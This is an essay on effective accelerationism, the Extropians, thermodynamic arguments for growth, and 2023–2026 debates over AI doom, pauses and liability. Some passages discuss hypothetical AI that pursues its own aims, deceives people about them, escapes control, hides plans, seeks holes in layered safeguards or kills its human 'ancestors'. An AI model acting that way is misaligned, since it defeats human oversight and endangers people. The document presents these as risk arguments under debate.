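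Land was more direct about their opponents. Lê proposed that if capitalism is already a kind of artificial intelligence, then politics is a Friendly AI project, and communism, fascism and social democracy are all attempts to control it. Land answered that AI safety and anti-capitalism were "strongly analogous, if not exactly the same thing". The analogy is loose, because capitalism can coexist with bans on particular products, as it already does with bans on selling untested medicines. Nate Soares wants to ban superintelligence but would leave nearly every other technology to the market.

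Land also gave Lê an argument that the safety camp could use. He said that capitalism began in northern Italy because rival city-states couldn't agree, so military engineers could take their inventions from one to the next, and that it has depended on such failures to coordinate ever since. He thought China had been extraordinarily good at preventing capitalism until foreign powers humiliated it. If this history is right, containment can work for a very long time where one authority is in charge, and it fails because of rivalry. An international treaty on superintelligence would try to remove that rivalry, so Land's argument suggests that it could succeed, though he would be sorry if it did.

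Around the start of 2026, Land visited San Francisco, making his first public appearance in the United States in almost a decade. About a hundred people came to a party for him at a mansion, and many of those who followed him out to a fire pit said they worked for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Midjourney. Kritik Bakis reports that they seemed unsure about the world they were building and wanted him to tell them what came next. The musician Grimes, who has long used accelerationist ideas in her songs, asked whether AI could serve human ends or would eat the universe, and said she felt an urge to make it stop. Land predicted that AI would persuade her that "technology eating the universe is more beautiful". A doomer might cite the same answer as an example of what could go wrong, since a machine that could change what people find beautiful wouldn't need their consent to anything.

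### Allies and activity up to 2026

In its first two years e/acc had no conferences or foundations. Malcolm Collins, who campaigns for higher birth rates and went looking for allies, told Dodds that it wasn't a movement in the way he had thought. It existed as posts, jokes and a loose network of people. Supporters did hold parties, including one at a San Francisco club in November 2023 that Verdon's company co-sponsored, with banners reading "ACCELERATE OR DIE". Grimes played there, saying that she deeply disagreed with the movement and wanted to encourage discussion in "enemy territory".

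That same month OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, who soon returned. Many e/acc supporters saw the firing as an attack by doomers, and Verdon said that nobody would trust doomers again. A person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that existential risk had played little part in the decision, and that the directors worried that they could not supervise Altman.

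In 2023, Tan described himself as a moderate Democrat and e/acc as nonpartisan. The following year, according to Lê's Aeon essay, people in the technology industry aligned with e/acc strongly supported Donald Trump with donations and a constant supply of memes. Evans adds that the movement celebrated Trump's victory and later Vice-President JD Vance's February 2025 speech in Paris, in which he called for lighter regulation of AI. Lê presents the Stargate Project, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest up to $500 billion in AI, as Trump's reward for this support. The companies involved had their own reasons to build data centres, so it is hard to judge how much e/acc contributed.

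Andreessen's investment firm has since done much to keep these ideas in circulation. In August 2025 it publicised *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025), a conversation about the thermodynamic roots of e/acc. Two months later, its staff spent part of an episode, *Monitoring the Situation #3* (Dell, Boyle and colleagues, 2025), explaining who Nick Land is. They thought listeners needed the explanation three years after the founders had cited him, which fits the impression that many people in e/acc's audience came to Land late, if at all.

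Nobody can speak for e/acc as a whole, and there is no clear record of a joint reply from its followers to the 2026 calls to slow AI down. The general answer in the Notes is to let the free market find out how to use a new technology and to ignore "fear-mongering". That is an argument against a treaty or a government order, but a much weaker one against a company that decides by itself to hold back a model, because such a company adds to the variety that the founders value and its competitors can still carry on.

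## Entropy and extropy: how physics is used by both movements

The founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc) defended free markets with an argument that starts from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. More than thirty years earlier, the Extropians had chosen their name in opposition to entropy, a concept from the same branch of physics. The two groups look like opposites because the founders of e/acc welcome the growth of entropy.

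### How living things keep their order

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a thing look the same from outside. Suppose a box holds 100 molecules of air, each equally likely to be in the left half or the right. Only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements has them all on the left, so the chance of that is about one in 10³⁰. A huge number of arrangements spread them roughly evenly, which is why air fills a room. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system almost never falls.

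One part of a system can still become more orderly if its surroundings become less so. When heat flows into something, its entropy rises by the heat divided by the temperature, and when heat flows out, its entropy falls by the same formula. A gram of water freezing at 0°C (273 kelvin) gives off 334 joules, so its entropy falls by 334 ÷ 273 = 1.22 joules per kelvin. If the surrounding air is at −10°C (263 kelvin), the air's entropy rises by 334 ÷ 263 = 1.27 joules per kelvin. The ice is more orderly than the water was, but the total entropy has gone up.

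Living things do something similar. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger argued in lectures in Dublin in 1943 that an organism "feeds on 'negative entropy'", an argument that Diffractions Collective's *Entropology* quotes at length. An animal's processes keep producing entropy, and if it accumulated, the animal would die. So the animal takes in food, which is highly ordered, and gives off heat and waste that carry the entropy away, and plants do the same with sunlight.

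### A metaphor with no units

Tom Bell, who coined "extropy" in 1988, wasn't quite the first to use the word. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* mentions an apparent use in a 1967 volume on cryogenics and another in a 1978 volume on cybernetics, though Bell may never have seen either. Max More wrote the definitions and kept changing them:

| Date | Kind of thing | What it includes |
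|---|---|---|
| Until July 1996 | A measure | Intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity, growth |
| July 1996 | An extent, in a person or culture | Intelligence, information, vitality, diversity, opportunity, personal growth |
| 1998 | An extent, in a system | Intelligence, information, order, vitality, capacity for improvement |
| 2003 | An extent, in a living or organisational system | Intelligence, functional order, vitality, capacity and drive for improvement |

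More dropped the word "measure" because Lyle Burkhead, a subscriber to the Extropians' list, asked him what the units were. More replied that extropy was "not a thing that can be measured scientifically", and that he hadn't meant it as the exact opposite of entropy in either physics or information theory. That December, in *The current definition of "extropy"* (More, 1996), he warned against "pseudo-precision" and repeated, "It's not a scientific measure." He called extropy a metaphor for the kinds of things Extropians value. In 1997, he added that scientists who wanted the inverse of entropy already had the word "negentropy".

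"Order", the item closest to physics, is missing from both of the 1996 definitions. It appears in More's version of 1998, and by 2003 the *Principles of Extropy* have narrowed it to "functional order". The narrowing makes sense, because a perfect crystal near absolute zero has almost no entropy, but nobody would call it intelligent or vital. (Lifeboat Foundation dates a definition much like the 2003 one to 1988, which is hard to square with More's messages of 1996.)

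Burkhead also asked why anybody should want to increase these things, even if they could be measured. More answered that Extropianism was a set of attitudes and values and had never been presented as a complete philosophy. He explained why he found the values attractive but didn't claim that physics obliged anyone to share them.

### The argument in the Notes

The founders of e/acc do try to get from physics to a way of living. Their argument is about free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* it runs roughly as follows:

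1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
2. Living things are good at capturing free energy, and copying themselves produces more things that capture it. Evolution is therefore a special case of dissipative adaptation.
3. Intelligence helps organisms find energy they would otherwise miss. Companies, states and whole civilisations continue the process on a larger scale.
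4. Physics therefore favours futures with larger and smarter civilisations. Effective accelerationism "aims to follow the 'will of the universe'" and bring those futures about sooner.

Other early texts make the same argument. In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés quotes a manifesto that claims to be based on the second law of thermodynamics and describes the universe as "an optimization process creating life which constantly expands".

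At the start of the Notes, the founders say that matter converts free energy into entropy, but when they later mention the will of the universe, they say that civilisations convert that energy into "utility". Entropy is a physical quantity, while utility is whatever somebody finds useful or good. A bonfire and a hospital can turn the same amount of energy into heat, but most people think only the hospital is worth paying for. The equations don't distinguish between them, so that preference must come from somewhere else.

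### What England found

England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, worked out the least heat that anything can give off while copying itself. The minimum is higher for things that copy themselves faster or last longer before falling apart. The bacterium *E. coli* divides every 20 minutes and consists largely of proteins whose bonds would last about 600 years, and England calculated that it gives off less than three times the minimum. He admired this efficiency and remarked that a bacterium producing half as much heat would be close to the physical limit. The Notes describe having more things that produce entropy faster as "more optimal, thermodynamically speaking". England's result is a minimum, so it does not imply that a cell should produce more heat than it must.

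A later idea, dissipative adaptation, explains how particles that something outside keeps pushing on, such as light or shaking, can come to look adapted to that push over time (England, 2015, *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly*). Some arrangements of the particles absorb more energy from the push than others. A burst of absorbed energy can carry the particles over a barrier into a new arrangement, and if they then lose that energy as heat, they don't have enough left to go back. Changes that happen while the particles are absorbing energy well therefore tend to last. England cites an experiment in which 40 metal beads in oil, under a strong voltage, moved from a random arrangement into branching shapes that dissipated energy faster.

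The essay *the predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, posted on the website LessWrong, identifies the paper that the founders cited as *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (Perunov, Marsland and England, 2014). The physicists compare two possible outcomes, A and B, for the same starting point and the same length of time. In simplified notation, they find that

ln(probability of A ÷ probability of B) = ΔS + ΔR + ΔΨ − ΔΦ,

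where each Δ is the value for A minus the value for B:

- S is the internal entropy of the outcome, which is higher if more arrangements produce it.
- R is the logarithm of the chance of running back to the start in the same time. It is higher when the barriers on the way are low, since low barriers make travel easier in both directions.
- Ψ is the average heat given off on the way, divided by the temperature.
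- Φ allows for how much that heat varies from one occasion to the next.

As an example with invented numbers, if outcomes A and B are alike except that Ψ is 5 higher for A, then A is e⁵, or about 150, times as likely as B. But if A is also harder to reach, so that its R is 10 lower, then B is about 150 times as likely as A. More heat makes an outcome more likely only if everything else is equal. Perunov and colleagues say that following the path with the highest average dissipation is not enough to predict a likely outcome, because variation in the heat may cancel the advantage.

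England has been careful about how widely his idea applies. In 2015 he called the assumption behind the general mechanism a "speculative hypothesis" that needed testing in particular systems, and he warned that the most likely result of driving a system is sometimes "a pile of broken shards". In 2020 Carroll, in *Jeremy England on Biology, Thermodynamics, and the Bible*, asked him what rule requires things to absorb energy as fast as possible. "There is no such rule," England answered. He described a simulation in which balls and springs, shaken at one frequency, formed structures that were unusually good at absorbing energy at that frequency. He had also studied systems that became unusually bad at absorbing it; the outcome depends on how the parts interact.

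England isn't known to have commented on e/acc. *Torah and the Thermodynamics of Life*, in the Jewish Review of Books, reports that he objected in the Wall Street Journal when the novelist Dan Brown used his research to make a point about religion. He told Carroll that he didn't want people to use his work "to push in a direction" that didn't interest him. He was talking about the quarrel between science and the Bible, so this is only indirect evidence of what he would think of a political movement using his work.

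### From a tendency to a forecast

The argument is weak both in its step from particles to civilisations and in its physics. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) describes dissipative adaptation as "still somewhat controversial", even among physicists. The underlying equation shows that a path which absorbs work is more likely than the same path in reverse. It doesn't show that this path is more likely than a completely different one from the same starting point, which is the comparison a forecaster needs.

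Nobody can calculate the other terms for anything as complicated as a planet, either. To find R for the whole Earth, a physicist would need to know the chemistry and biology that the equation was supposed to make unnecessary. The LessWrong essay accepts England's derivation but concludes that it has little predictive power at that scale. The equation also requires an energy source outside the system, so it doesn't apply to the universe as a whole, which has no known external source. And if the universe did aim to maximise entropy, black holes would serve that aim better than life, because they contain far more entropy than all the stars and living things together. A civilisation that prevented two black holes from merging could cancel out all the entropy it had ever added.

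The best defence of the founders on this point came from a reader of the essay, who argued that England's equation applies to any system that meets its conditions, so one should look for a system, perhaps a small pool on the early Earth, in which the balance does tip towards life. That may be right, and it would be an interesting fact about how life began. But a forecast about civilisations requires the balance to keep tipping the same way for billions of years and at every scale, and the founders give no reason to expect that.

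The essay also asks whether a tree turns more sunlight into heat than the bare soil it stands on. Another reader thought it did, and the essay's author replied that it depends on details such as the colour of the soil. A similar comparison is possible for whole planets with some simple arithmetic. Sunlight delivers about 340 watts per square metre, averaged over the Earth's surface. A planet reflects a fraction of this, called its albedo, absorbs the rest, and settles at the temperature at which it radiates away as much as it absorbs. Radiation carries entropy equal to 4/3 of its energy divided by its temperature, and sunlight arrives at about 5,770 kelvin, so

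entropy produced = 4/3 × power absorbed × (1/planet's temperature − 1/5,770).

| | Earth | Lifeless, Moon-like surface at the same distance |
|---|---|---|
| Albedo | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Power absorbed (watts per square metre) | 238 | 303 |
| Radiating temperature (kelvin) | 255 | 270 |
| Entropy produced (watts per square metre per kelvin) | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The lifeless surface produces more entropy because it is darker. The calculation leaves out the entropy that light gains when a planet scatters it back into space, but including it would only narrow the gap, not close it. Higher entropy production therefore doesn't indicate more life.

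This tests only the strongest reading of the Notes, that a planet's entropy production shows how much life it has. Earth is bright mainly because of clouds and ice, and it would probably have plenty of both without life. Life might still make Earth produce more entropy than it would otherwise, since forests are darker than sand, but that is a much smaller claim than saying the universe tends towards bigger civilisations.

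### From a forecast to a duty

Even if the forecast is correct and physics does favour larger and smarter civilisations, the argument has another weak step, from what will happen to what people should do. The LessWrong essay points out that high infant mortality was natural too, and people rightly did not accept it. If the tendency towards such civilisations were as strong as gravity, nobody would need to join a movement to support it. A commenter under the Notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that the nutrients in her body return to the soil.

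One supporter replied in the same discussion that life is worth expanding, so whatever expands it is good and whatever threatens it, such as a deadly virus, is bad. He said the idea was never to let things happen because the universe wills them. His argument is much better, but it relies on a value that doesn't come from physics. Anyone who already thinks life is worth expanding can say so without mentioning entropy, as the Extropians did.

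The founders' replies to what they call AGI alarmists are mostly about evolution. They say that if every earlier species had been afraid of being superseded, humans would never have existed. That gives humans a reason to be glad about the past, but the earlier species gained nothing from it, and people who fear AI expect to be in their position. The founders also say that nobody need worry about intelligent machines without consciousness, because these would be at a thermodynamic disadvantage. They offer no evidence for this, and Nautilus' *How do you say life in physics* (2016) reports that England avoids the word "consciousness" because it is too loaded. Their third reply is that holding civilisation in a static equilibrium would be a catastrophe. Most people in the safety camp agree, and want to stop only one technology.

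The physics also doesn't support hurrying. A civilisation that destroys itself stops capturing energy, so someone who wanted to capture as much as possible over billions of years should accept a short delay for a small gain in safety. Bostrom applied the same reasoning to happy lives in 2003. The founders could answer that machines would keep capturing energy after people were gone. This is consistent with the Notes, but it gives people who want to survive no reason to take part.

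### Whether the two movements disagree about entropy

As far as physics is concerned, the two movements' disagreement over entropy is mostly verbal. Extropians wanted more intelligence and more life, and both produce entropy. Max More admitted as much to Burkhead when he said that Extropian aims would probably need ever more energy: "Try going to the stars on a small energy budget." The Extropians opposed what "entropy" suggests in ordinary speech, such as decay, disorder and death. A message to the list about how to define extropy described it as the opposite of entropy's "metaphorical connotations", not of entropy itself. The founders of e/acc welcome rising entropy as a sign that civilisation is growing, not because they look forward to decay.

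Giulio Prisco, the Extropian who welcomed e/acc in 2023, saw no conflict. In Turing Church he agreed that people "should align with the will of the universe", though he doubted that today's physics could explain how life and consciousness arise.

The two positions really differ when the same good takes different amounts of energy to achieve. Suppose the members of two civilisations are equally intelligent, healthy and free, but one civilisation uses half as much energy. More's definition gives no reason to prefer the wasteful one, and by 1996 he had removed "energy" from the list. Anyone who takes the opening of the Notes literally should prefer the wasteful one, because it turns more free energy into entropy. Many supporters of e/acc would surely choose the efficient one, or would want it to use the saved energy to grow. They would then be judging civilisations by something other than entropy,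 and their values would be hard to tell from the Extropians'.

### Extropic

Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc who posted as Beff Jezos, also drew on thermodynamics in his business. His company, Extropic, planned to use "the power of out-of-equilibrium thermodynamics" to build a new kind of computer for generative AI, according to an announcement that Turing Church quoted in December 2023. Extropic had raised $14.1 million by then.

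Such a chip is meant to make use of noise. Heat makes the voltages in any circuit jitter, and ordinary digital chips use signals strong enough that the jitter doesn't affect the result. Generative AI models choose each output at random from a range of likely ones, so an ordinary chip running them suppresses natural randomness and then has to calculate an imitation of it. A thermodynamic chip would let the circuit jitter in a controlled way and read the random choices off directly. Whether this saves energy in practice depends on how precisely engineers can control the noise and whether useful AI models can run on such hardware.

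The chip's fluctuating circuits obey the same physics whether or not the universe has a will, so a working chip would be no evidence that it has one. If the chip saved energy, it would also produce less entropy per answer, but cheaper computing might increase use so much that total entropy production still rose.

Verdon isn't known to have explained the company's name. Extropy Institute had used "extropic" for years to describe anything that embodies or furthers extropy, so he may have taken it from there. But as a physicist who works with entropy, he could also have made the word up by changing one letter of "entropic".

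## Extropian veterans against AI doom and the pause, 2023 to 2026

Max More, Robin Hanson and several other veterans of the Extropian movement want AI development to continue. They argue from probabilities, the behaviour of institutions and the record of earlier technologies rather than from thermodynamics. Since 2023 their main opponent has been Eliezer Yudkowsky.

### The proposals they answer

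The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with existential risk, published the open letter of March 2023. The institute wanted laboratories to use the six-month halt to agree on safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't stop. Yudkowsky didn't sign because he thought the institute was asking for too little. A week later, in Time magazine, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and said that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He expected that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die.

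Reason (2023), a libertarian magazine, took OpenAI's side against the letter. Sam Altman had written that OpenAI released weaker versions of its technology first to avoid "one shot to get it right" situations. The magazine approved, arguing that people have usually gained knowledge by trial and error rather than foresight. Max More had been saying much the same since 2004.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a disagreement within the safety camp about tone. Some think a moderate message keeps them on good terms with universities, industry and government. Yudkowsky's institute thinks the public is tired of carefully tested messages and might respond to a blunt one. The book's blunt title is easy to criticize, because a reason to think people might survive superintelligence counts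 against the title's claim even if it leaves plenty of reason for a halt.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a milder proposal in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate on the speed of progress, and countries to cooperate. None of More, Hanson, Anders Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More or Perry Metzger is known to have replied to it, although Hanson wrote against pausing AI that year.

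### More's existential opportunity

More's main reply to the events of spring 2023 was an essay called "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity". He argued that people who talk only about existential risk leave out the chance that superintelligence will make life far better than anyone has imagined. He also questioned how likely the disaster was, starting from a list by the essayist Rohit Krishnan of eight things that would all have to be true. The AI would need to:

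- have real intelligence
- pursue aims of its own
- be able to act in the world
- be uncontrollable
- be the only one of its kind
- have an alien morality
- improve itself
- deceive people

Krishnan expected machines to match or exceed people in several areas within a decade, but he didn't worry about extinction. In *A few questions for policymaking in the age of AI*, he called the six-month pause "impossible to enforce, and pointless even if you did".

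Max More wanted to rely mainly on courts and insurers to make AI safe. Makers and users of AI would be liable under existing product, property and contract law for the harm they caused, and insurance would compensate accident victims. He preferred this to a central Department of AI, and cited the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a classic example of harmful regulation. He also recommended the work of Gordon Tullock, an economist who studied how officials and interest groups use government for their own ends.

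More complains that industries capture the agencies that regulate them, which should make the agencies lenient, but he also thinks the nuclear regulator blocked too much. The two complaints are consistent if an agency is lenient with established companies and strict with newcomers. That would hurt competition, but it might still slow the most advanced AI, depending on how the agency treated the largest companies.

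David Wood, whose reply to More is also the source here for much of the essay's argument, accused More of offering only two choices, to stop or to rush. Wood imagined travellers who see a fertile valley beyond a river that may contain alligators, and who can look for a better place to cross or build a bridge. More answered on 26 June 2023 that he had never proposed rushing, and that several measures in his essay would slow AI development compared with doing nothing. He said that if he had been thinking as Wood described, he would have called for AI companies to be exempt from liability. More therefore differs from people who want AI as fast as possible, though a supporter of the pause letter would think his measures much too weak.

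### Multiplying and adding

Wood's more damaging objection was to the arithmetic. Krishnan's list suggests multiplying the probabilities of eight conditions, but the result is very sensitive to the inputs. If each condition has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all eight are true is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. At 90% each, it is 0.9⁸, or 43%.

Wood replied that an AI could also cause a catastrophe if somebody misconfigured or hacked it, if it had a design flaw or met conditions its makers hadn't foreseen, or if it interacted badly with other AIs. Each extra route raises the total risk. With four independent routes to disaster, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

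Both calculations assume independence, meaning that learning whether one thing is true tells you nothing about the others. The same individual probabilities can give very different answers without that assumption:

| How the items are related | All eight conditions hold (50% each) | At least one of four routes occurs (5% each) |
|---|---|---|
| They always occur together | 50% | 5% |
| They are independent | 0.4% | 19% |
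| They never all hold, and no two routes coincide | 0% | 20% |

Krishnan's conditions probably occur together. An AI that has its own aims and can improve itself is more likely to escape control, and if its aims differ from ours, it has a reason to deceive us about them. The correct method is to multiply the chance of the first condition by the chance of the second *given the first*, and so on. If the first has a 50% chance and each of the other seven has a 95% chance once the earlier ones hold, the combined chance is 0.5 × 0.95⁷, or about 35%. For separate routes to disaster, a common cause such as careless developers would make the total chance lower than if the routes were independent. Dependence therefore weakens More's side of the argument, though it slightly helps him against Wood's.

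The result also depends on whether each condition is necessary. Bostrom had argued that rival AIs might keep one another in check without protecting people. If he was right, the AI needn't be the only one of its kind. Removing a condition that has a 50% probability doubles the product.

Max More accepted part of this. He said that Wood's second point had made him think the most, and that he had been uneasy about multiplying probabilities and so had listed obstacles to disaster in the essay instead. He still thought that a list of conditions mostly suited the particular scenario of AI doom, but he agreed that adding probabilities made sense for AI risks as a whole. This is a reasonable reading of what each man was estimating. But a list of obstacles without probabilities shows only that several things would have to go wrong, not that doom is unlikely, since someone can accept the whole list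 and think that most of them probably will go wrong.

### Brakes on the singularity

In 2025 More returned to the question of speed in "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" (22 June) and "The Non-Singular Singularity" (24 August). He had been predicting a surge rather than a singularity since 1998, and repeated the prediction in *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012).

The obstacles are economic, organisational, legal and psychological. Factories took a long time to reorganise around electricity, as offices later did around computers. Software for managing customers works only if salespeople share their leads, which those on commission may prefer to keep. Countries regulate AI differently, and many people distrust it. Max More also doubted that human-level AI would quickly become superhuman, because processing information faster doesn't necessarily make hard problems easier.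 He thought further progress would need a better understanding of intelligence. When he had raised the same doubt in 1998, the year he proposed the surge, Yudkowsky told sceptical readers to study the seed AI he himself had designed, but nobody ever built it, so it couldn't settle the matter.

In the second essay, More asked whether people could keep technological change accelerating while avoiding an intelligence explosion and a future that nobody can predict. A reader asked in the comments whether change was accelerating. By the reader's figures, American productivity rose by 110% between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79% between 1985 and 2020, a fall from about 2.1% a year to 1.7%. In reply, someone, possibly More himself, agreed that economic growth had shown "no sign" of speeding up, but added that many believers in the singularity expect a sudden break in the trend. If they are right, the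 earlier figures are little help in predicting it.

These brakes mostly slow the use of AI in the economy. An AI improving itself inside a data centre doesn't have to wait for salespeople to share their leads, so More's evidence about offices and factories has little bearing on self-improvement. His doubts about superhuman AI are more relevant, but they rest on a guess about what intelligence requires, as does Yudkowsky's confidence.

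More's doubts also weaken one of his own reasons for opposing a pause, that AI could help cure ageing. Prisco reports in *A conversation with Max More* that he has become more hopeful about the near future, while More has become more cautious. More doubted that today's large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, would soon solve ageing, and expected regulation and culture to slow the adoption of new technology at first. A six-month delay in training larger models may cause fewer deaths if cures will be slow to arrive anyway.

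### Hanson from UberTool to descendants

Hanson gave More's expectation of gradual change a more general economic basis. In *Fund UberTool?*, part of his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he pointed out that tools help people make other tools, sometimes in a circle, as when better machine tools make better engines, which power better machine tools. When the circle is short and each tool greatly improves the next, all of them can improve together very fast. Hanson called this a storm of mutual improvement and said that such storms usually run out quickly. He counted no more than three in human history that had substantially raised the world economy's growth rate. He asked readers whether they would fund a company, UberTool, that promised to start another one by itself.

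Yudkowsky thought Hanson had put AI in the wrong category. Intelligence designs all the other tools, so a machine that improves its own intelligence isn't just another tool in the circle. Hanson's three storms show that large changes in growth are rare, but no machine like the one Yudkowsky described had ever existed, so the historical record can't show that it would fail.

In September 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts, a research group, that it was the wrong time to put much effort into AI risk. He argued that researchers would know more about the problem later and could use their resources elsewhere in the meantime, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. This was good advice if the danger was far away and would give plenty of warning, but Yudkowsky rejected both assumptions.

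By 2023 Hanson was often writing about AI. He asked readers who feared a future with AI to imagine one in which people had somehow prevented it forever. He also proposed making AI companies liable for the harm they cause. Nobody can sue after an extinction, but Hanson expected many near misses for every extinction, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and fails. If courts award high enough damages for the near misses, companies will take care to avoid both them and extinction.

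The difficulty is the size of the damages. Suppose courts value each of eight billion lives at only $1 million, and there are a hundred near misses for every extinction. For a company to take the full loss into account, each near miss would have to cost it an extra $80 trillion, far more than any company or insurer could pay. A company can lose only what it owns, so it has no financial reason to worry about damages beyond that. Liability could still encourage a good deal of care, and it would work much better for AI accidents that hurt thousands of people than for one that threatened everybody.

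Hanson set out his current position in *This time is always different*, a 2026 post about the campaign to pause AI. He observes that people who fear a new technology have usually welcomed earlier ones, and can always name some way the new one is unprecedented. Regions where they blocked a change have, he says, done badly on average. He therefore wants concrete reasons to expect AI to be worse than previous big changes. He accepts that AI may move faster, affect more of society and take people's jobs, but not that it is an alien species, will merge into a single agent or is impossible to forecast. He would set up insurance against job losses and use liability "to modestly deter the worse scenarios".

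Hanson's most distinctive claim is that AIs are our descendants. Engineers train them on human writing, so they inherit human culture, including some respect for ancestors. He thinks we should treat them with the indulgence we usually show our descendants, and expect them to differ from us and win conflicts with us. Moravec said much the same about his mind children. Hanson admits that descendants might kill their ancestors but says this is "hardly something to expect". When a reader objected that one species often drives another to extinction, the reply in the comments was that expecting something means giving it a probability above 50%. By that definition, someone who puts the chance of AIs killing us at 30% could agree with Hanson and still strongly want a pause.

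Hanson objects to a pause partly because a committee able to impose one worldwide would be frighteningly powerful. He also knows of no committee that has blocked a big change until it seemed good and then allowed it. Medicine is a partial counterexample, since regulators routinely hold drugs back until trials are finished and then approve many of them, but no drug regulator has worldwide authority. Hanson adds that people learn about AI mostly by using it, so they wouldn't learn much during a pause. His objection to a powerful committee has less force against Amodei's evaluators, who would study AI while companies continued to develop it.

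Readers found two further weaknesses in the historical argument. First, when opponents of a dangerous technology win, it never spreads, so the changes people can study are mostly the ones that turned out well. Second, the regions that did badly fell behind neighbours that had gone ahead, and under a global pause there would be no such neighbours. A global pause could still deprive everyone of the technology's benefits, but the regional record doesn't measure that loss.

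Hanson doesn't seem to have changed his mind about doom. One reader suggested that he used to think AGI was decades or centuries away and now thought it was close. The reply was that the post wasn't about timing. But Hanson writes that he does "now see our world as going bad" because of too many big cultural changes. He still doesn't welcome a brake on AI, one of the biggest changes, because he sees little prospect of usefully slowing change overall and little point in blocking a few changes at random.

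### Metzger and the Alliance for the Future

Perry Metzger, who went from arguing to lobbying, chairs the Alliance for the Future, a non-profit set up in Washington in 2024 to "oppose the escalating panic around AI". Its *About Us* page describes him as a computer scientist with an AI company still working in secret. The e/acc founder Guillaume Verdon also sits on the Alliance's three-member board.

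Metzger and Verdon run the Alliance together, which connects the Extropians to e/acc more closely than Prisco's approval of e/acc in 2023. Metzger reportedly also helped to start the Extropians' mailing list, but the public archive lacks the list's first five years, so it can't be used to confirm this. The Alliance is good evidence that an Extropian and an accelerationist agree about AI policy. It doesn't show that Verdon got his ideas from Metzger, even if Metzger did help to start the list, because it began about two years after Verdon and his co-author published their principles.

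### The debate of January 2026

More, Vita-More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky met online, without a moderator, on 9 January 2026 at an event held by the transhumanist association Humanity+. In *AI and Human Change*, Vita-More (2025) had invited people to hear four old friends talk without a script. She complained that the public argument had shrunk to a choice between total prohibition and unquestioned acceleration, and promised listeners better questions but no reassurance. The fullest account of the conversation is Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary of the recording.

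Yudkowsky based his case on black boxes, systems whose inner workings even their makers don't understand. More asked whether the danger came from the particular methods behind today's models or from any superintelligence at all. Yudkowsky said that any black-box system would produce remarkably similar problems. Friendly AI was supposed to be a clean design from the beginning, but the field had gone straight to black boxes. Researchers are now trying to read the insides of existing models, which he compared to playing a game against an alien whose mind you can read but who is smarter than you and getting smarter. He added that he wouldn't trust people even with a transparent system, given how they had handled AI so far.

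More found the scenarios in Yudkowsky's book compelling as stories, but he thought the conclusion had been fixed in advance. He didn't see why AIs with different starting points, training and pressures would all turn against people, or why they wouldn't make trade-offs and settle for a result that was good enough. Yudkowsky answered that an AI with a thousand goals, none of them friendly to you, will treat you just like an AI with one, in the same way that Bill Gates wants many different things but won't give you a billion dollars. This answer addresses the variety of goals better than it addresses More's point that AIs might settle for good enough. An AI that wanted only a little might leave people alone, but if there are many AIs, one that always wants more is enough to threaten people.

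More also argued that LLMs were running out of good training data and hadn't done anything truly novel. The second claim was already hard to defend, since both he and Prisco acknowledged in their conversation that AI was helping with mathematical proofs.

Sandberg, who had spent years at Oxford studying existential risk, took a position between them. He thought the human brain was also a messy system with unclear and changing goals, and that nobody could prove such a system perfectly safe. He proposed using several layers of imperfect safeguards. This is called the Swiss cheese model because each layer has holes, like a slice of cheese, but the holes rarely line up. If four independent layers each fail one time in ten, all four fail together one time in 10,000. Over 10,000 dangerous attempts, the chance of at least one complete failure is about 63%. Sandberg conceded that the safeguards would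 fail eventually, and said the practical question was whether people could add enough layers.

The layers also have to be independent, like Krishnan's conditions. If one trick gets through every layer and an AI finds it in 2% of attempts, the overall failure rate is at least 2%, however many layers there are. Unlike an accident, an intelligent opponent looks for holes, so layers are a better defence against careless or moderately capable systems than against the superintelligence in Yudkowsky's title. Yudkowsky reminded Sandberg that the title isn't "it might maybe possibly kill you."

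Sandberg distinguished nuclear weapons, which need control from above, from computer viruses, which antivirus companies and friendly hackers keep in check without a central authority. He guessed that AI belonged somewhere in between. In the short term, he was more worried about people using AI to do harm. He said he had nearly made a bioweapon with an LLM's help, and that a biosecurity researcher, at first dismissive, had turned pale when Sandberg mentioned another paper he was reading. It isn't clear from the summary whether he meant a design on paper or laboratory work, so the story is weak evidence of what an ordinary person could do.

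Vita-More asked Yudkowsky what he would do about people who broke an agreement not to build AI. He described a treaty between the United States and China that banned anyone from building it. If North Korea did so anyway, the two powers would bomb its data centres with conventional weapons because they feared AI more than nuclear war. Mindplex reports that he would count this as a success if humanity survived, even if it started a conventional war. Sandberg thought the idea was less fanciful than it sounded, since treaties and their dull technical documents strongly affect how governments behave. He thought monitoring was a bigger problem, because AI is becoming smaller and more efficient, while making nuclear weapons still requires huge enrichment plants.

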